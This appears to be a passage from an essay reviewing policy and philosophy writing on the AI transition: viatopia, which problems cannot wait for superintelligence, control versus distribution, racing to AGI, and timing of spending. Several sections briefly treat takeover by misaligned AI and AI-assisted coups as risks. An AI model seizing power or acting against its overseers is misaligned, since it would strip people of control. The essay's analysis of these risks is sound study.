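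Ord asks for less than Hanson suggests. He wants people to be confident about their broad direction before each bold and possibly irreversible step, and would keep binding international rules to a minimum. However, his examples of such steps include genetic improvements to human biology. Hanson is right that it would take a lot of power to stop the countries that wanted to go ahead, as Ord's approach would require.

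*The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes a long stage before the transition instead of after it. It argues that people are too bad at moral philosophy and long-term strategy, and too unaware of how bad they are, to build very powerful technology yet. If that is true, a halt to building it would have to last until people improved, which might not happen.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, proposes the more general goal of reaching a viatopia, "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". Society can sensibly aim for this state before it knows what the best future is, just as lost hikers can climb to higher ground before they know where they should end up. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. MacAskill doesn't want to design a utopia, because earlier generations' ideal societies now look dystopian. He also thinks solving urgent problems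 one by one isn't enough, since many will arrive together and people will need a way to choose between them.

His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and public debate in which better arguments tend to win. He also wants to keep many futures possible and to make arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them, but these two goals are harder to combine. For example, a constitution that protects free debate forever rules out some futures. Even so, the concept of viatopia is useful for setting priorities because it lets people work on the later world without knowing what the ideal society would be. They only need to judge whether survivors will be able to notice and correct mistakes.

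### What can't wait for superintelligence

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse examine which problems people can safely leave to survivors. They expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect this progress to bring a series of "grand challenges", developments that force people to make important decisions that are hard to reverse. Besides AI takeover, these include new weapons, seizures of power, competing claims to resources in space, and AI so persuasive that societies can no longer reason well together.

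A sceptic might say that only alignment needs work now, because an aligned superintelligence could solve the other challenges and a misaligned one would make them irrelevant. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some problems. For example, a chemist who searches for new drugs by hand makes a difference only until AI can search much faster. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later.

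Some challenges will come before superintelligence can help with them. A group could use AI well short of superintelligence to seize power in a country, and it would then control whatever better AI came next. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this risk to arise before the risk of AI takeover, because an AI-driven coup is easier with help from powerful people.

The best chance to influence some other challenges comes long before they arrive. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons, which may affect how large drone armies become. The last major treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Even if superintelligence could draft a perfect treaty in seconds, governments would still take months or years to negotiate it. Politicians and chief executives also tend to stay in their jobs for years, so anyone who wants responsible people in charge when superintelligence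 arrives has to start well before then.

Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will win the race for superintelligence. If one country has an 80% chance of winning all the world's resources and its rival has a 20% chance, they could agree in advance to split the resources 80 to 20 whoever wins. If each country values resources at the square root of its share, so that the first ones matter most, the deal raises the stronger country's expected value from 0.80 to 0.89 and the weaker one's from 0.20 to 0.45. After the race, the winner would gain nothing from such a deal and would have a strong reason to break one it had already signed. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making the promise credible is very challenging.

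### A test for what to leave until later

These exceptions suggest three questions about any problem that people are tempted to postpone:

1. Will the problem arise before AI can help to solve it?
2. Will the chance to act close before then?
3. Can early work change the result?

A problem deserves work now if early work can change the result and later work would come too late, either because the harm would already have happened or because the chance to prevent it would have passed.

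| Problem | Arises before help? | Chance to act closes? | Early work changes the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Yes, for the first systems able to take over | Yes, if one of them does | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| Space governance | Probably not | Yes, once treaties or first claims set the pattern | Possibly, if strong states obey the rules |
| Treatment of digital minds | Possibly, since nobody knows which systems are conscious | Partly, as laws and business habits form | Yes for basic protections, doubtful for final answers |
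| Income distribution | Yes, if jobs disappear first | Yes for ownership and political power, no for the size of payments | Yes, while most people still have leverage |

Alignment passes most clearly, although some of the work on later systems can wait for help from the first aligned ones.

Space governance qualifies as a priority only because the chance to act may close. Russia's territory grew fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and the country still benefits. A country with a brief lead in AI could gain a similarly lasting advantage in space without attacking anyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to reach major new space agreements by around 2027. They suggested requiring broad international consent for missions beyond the solar system, or setting limits that take effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.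 Governments might accept such rules easily because they have no plans that the rules would block, but they might break them just as easily later. The main benefit would be that a violation would give other countries clear grounds to intervene while they were still strong enough to do so.

*Digital minds* are AI systems that might have experiences that matter morally. Companies have reasons to sell AI that seems to have feelings, and also reasons to train AI to deny having any, so a system's statements about itself will be poor evidence. Granting AI systems too many rights early on could be a serious mistake, and so could granting too few. For example, a rule of one vote per copy would give most political power to whichever system copied itself fastest. People with better science will probably answer these questions better, so early work should favour modest protections that later governments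 can revise. The law could, for instance, let a system leave a situation it objects to, and forbid its owner from simply reloading an earlier copy. Property rights are a harder case because they might give AI systems less reason to seize power but might also speed up gradual disempowerment.

The urgent part of income distribution is making sure people keep enough power to insist on being paid. They can settle the size of any payments later, when the economy is much larger. Voting rights and broad ownership of AI companies should therefore come before the details of a basic income.

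### When protection against one danger increases another

Some measures make the transition safer but the later world more dangerous. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026), a computer scientist at OpenAI and Harvard, looks back from an imagined future in which the arrival of AGI has gone very badly. Barak finds that some dangers call for more control, such as limits on who can use the best models or publish AI research. Other dangers call for distributing AI more widely, so that no small group has much better AI than everyone else.

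Control mostly protects against dangers of the transition, such as terrorists with AI-designed weapons, while distribution mostly protects against permanent rule by a few. But Barak also favours distribution as a defence against cyberattacks, because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers. A small hospital that could never afford overnight security staff could afford AI to do the job. He is less sure about biological weapons, and sees limiting what models will explain as a way to allow time for better vaccines and early detection.

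A measure can reduce the risk it targets and still raise the total risk. Suppose a government puts all advanced AI development into one secure project. This lowers the risk of a takeover during the transition from 10% to 6%, but raises the later risk of permanent tyranny from 5% to 12%. Total risk rises from 14.5% to 17.3%. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention the same trade-off, noting that a single project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety but make it easier for a few people to seize power.

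Too much control could bring back the dangers of the transition. In Barak's most detailed scenario, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic, and the US government panics and stops the public release of new models, leaving only laboratories and the security services with the best AI. China starts a secret programme, rumours frighten both sides, and whichever one thinks it has a temporary advantage is tempted to strike first. Barak works for a company that makes money by releasing models widely, which is a reason to check his argument carefully. But secrecy did make Cold War rivals more afraid of each other, which supports his argument.

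Barak also lists measures that would help in most of his scenarios, including better alignment, stronger defences against cyberattacks and pathogens, laws against AI surveillance, and access to strong AI for courts, legislatures and journalists. AI could be a good inspector of governments because people can erase its memory afterwards, so it could examine secrets that no human inspector would be allowed to see. He wouldn't rely on a model's good character to stop a coup. A model inside a classified system has too little information to recognise a coup, and he doesn't want AI to make that decision anyway.

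### Winning the race doesn't end the danger

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the first country to reach AGI would still face most of the danger. It responds to people who want their country to get there first, even if it must sacrifice some safety, because the winner could dominate everyone else. The paper lists five catastrophic risks: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a collapse after many smaller disruptions, and a gradual loss of human power. Solving alignment removes only the first. Any of the five could also happen long after AGI arrives. For example, a much more powerful generation of systems might be unsafe even if the first was safe.

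A supporter of racing could answer that if the dangers last, it matters even more who manages them. That is a fair point, but managing several of the risks depends on treaties, laws and public debate, which need time and openness, and racing reduces both. The winner might also be unable to dominate others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think dominance could require a lead of many generations of AI, and a rival that is falling behind can steal models or sabotage data centres.

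Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the choice of whether to race as a game between two countries. Each country gets 3 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing would give each country 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the added risks. Racing is still the better response to a rival that is certain to race, since 1 is more than 0, though they are unsure that a country should really do it.

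Their case therefore depends on whether restraint makes the rival more likely to hold back. If the rival is 90% likely to race against a country that races, racing has an expected payoff of 1.3. Restraint does better if it lowers that chance below about 57%. With the original payoff of 2, the chance would have had to fall below about 27%. These thresholds are rough, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only to rank the outcomes. But they show how dangers that outlast the race make cooperation worth trying even with a rival that may not respond.

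### Spending now or saving for later

Someone who expects to know more in the future may want to save money instead of spending it now. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records his view in September 2019 that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He thought people would understand the problem better later and that money spent early would not be available for other things, so he wanted a compelling reason not to wait.

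A donor who saves for a year earns a return, i, and may learn to spend each dollar better, which raises its effect by a proportion k. But there is also a chance, h, that the opportunity closes during the year. Saving is better if

(1 + i)(1 + k)(1 − h) > 1

With a 7% return and a 10% chance that the opportunity closes, a year of learning has to make each dollar about 4% more effective to justify the wait. If the chance of closing is 30%, the figure is about 34%.

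Hanson's advice was more convincing in 2019 than it is now, at least for alignment. Researchers then had no highly capable models to study, and the transition seemed further away, so k was probably higher and h lower. His advice still makes sense for the final legal status of digital minds, where answers should keep improving, but less so for a space treaty that governments may sign next year.

Some kinds of influence don't last. Machine-learning researchers can influence reckless companies by refusing to work for them, but only while those companies need their labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that these researchers organise soon, because they will lose most of this leverage once AI automates their research.

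Saving for the settled world also has problems. If the world economy grew by 30% a year and a fund by 10%, the fund's share of world wealth would halve about every four years. A fund that owned shares in the leading AI companies might keep up, but it would still depend on a future government respecting its property.

An alternative is to prepare now and act later. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on a clear sign that very rapid progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Governments could write emergency rules that take effect when that sign appears. If it never appeared, they would have lost little more than the effort of drafting the rules.

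### Whether present work can improve a settled world

All of this assumes that people today can predictably affect the later world. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen questioned this in an online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He worried that the effects of work to improve values and institutions would fade without some kind of lock-in, and asked MacAskill whether the case for this work depends on expecting lock-in soon.

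MacAskill answered that he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He added that an early change doesn't have to last forever itself, because it can influence a later event that does have permanent effects. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in, though he hadn't thought about it much.

The value of working on the later world now depends heavily on how soon lock-in comes. Suppose a new norm on digital minds has a 50% chance of disappearing in each decade. Its chance of becoming permanent is 50% if lock-in comes after ten years, but only about 3% if it comes after fifty. People who expect a fast transition therefore have more reason to work on the later world now, though they also have more reason to worry about the transition.

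Lasting influence is worth prioritizing only if people can tell whether it will be good. An advocate whose proposals help 55% of the time and do equal harm the other 45% achieves, on average, only a tenth as much as someone who is always right. This is a serious problem for detailed plans about how a distant society should live, but less so for attempts to prevent permanent tyranny, which people with very different values can agree is bad.

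MacAskill also replies that very few people work on these questions, so a little effort may achieve a lot. By contrast, he expects large sums to become available for preventing extinction as the evidence of danger grows. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay more than $1 trillion to reduce by 0.1 percentage points the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Tremlett doubted that a number meant for much smaller decisions could support this estimate. Whatever the exact sum, most people want to survive, but few have an opinion on questions such as who should own other stars.

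The field may also be more tractable than it looks. MacAskill was once very sceptical about work on AI takeover, when almost the only places to do it were MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Years of basic research and new organisations changed his mind. This is a single example, chosen because it went well, but it supports spending at least enough to find out what is possible.

Tyler John, another participant, described attempts to steer the long-run future as, roughly, power grabs by people with particular values. If he is right, other people have good reason to resist such attempts. Making early rules temporary, as Forethought recommends for new global agreements, might reassure opponents. The people who wrote the rules would lose some lasting influence, but their successors could undo mistakes more easily.
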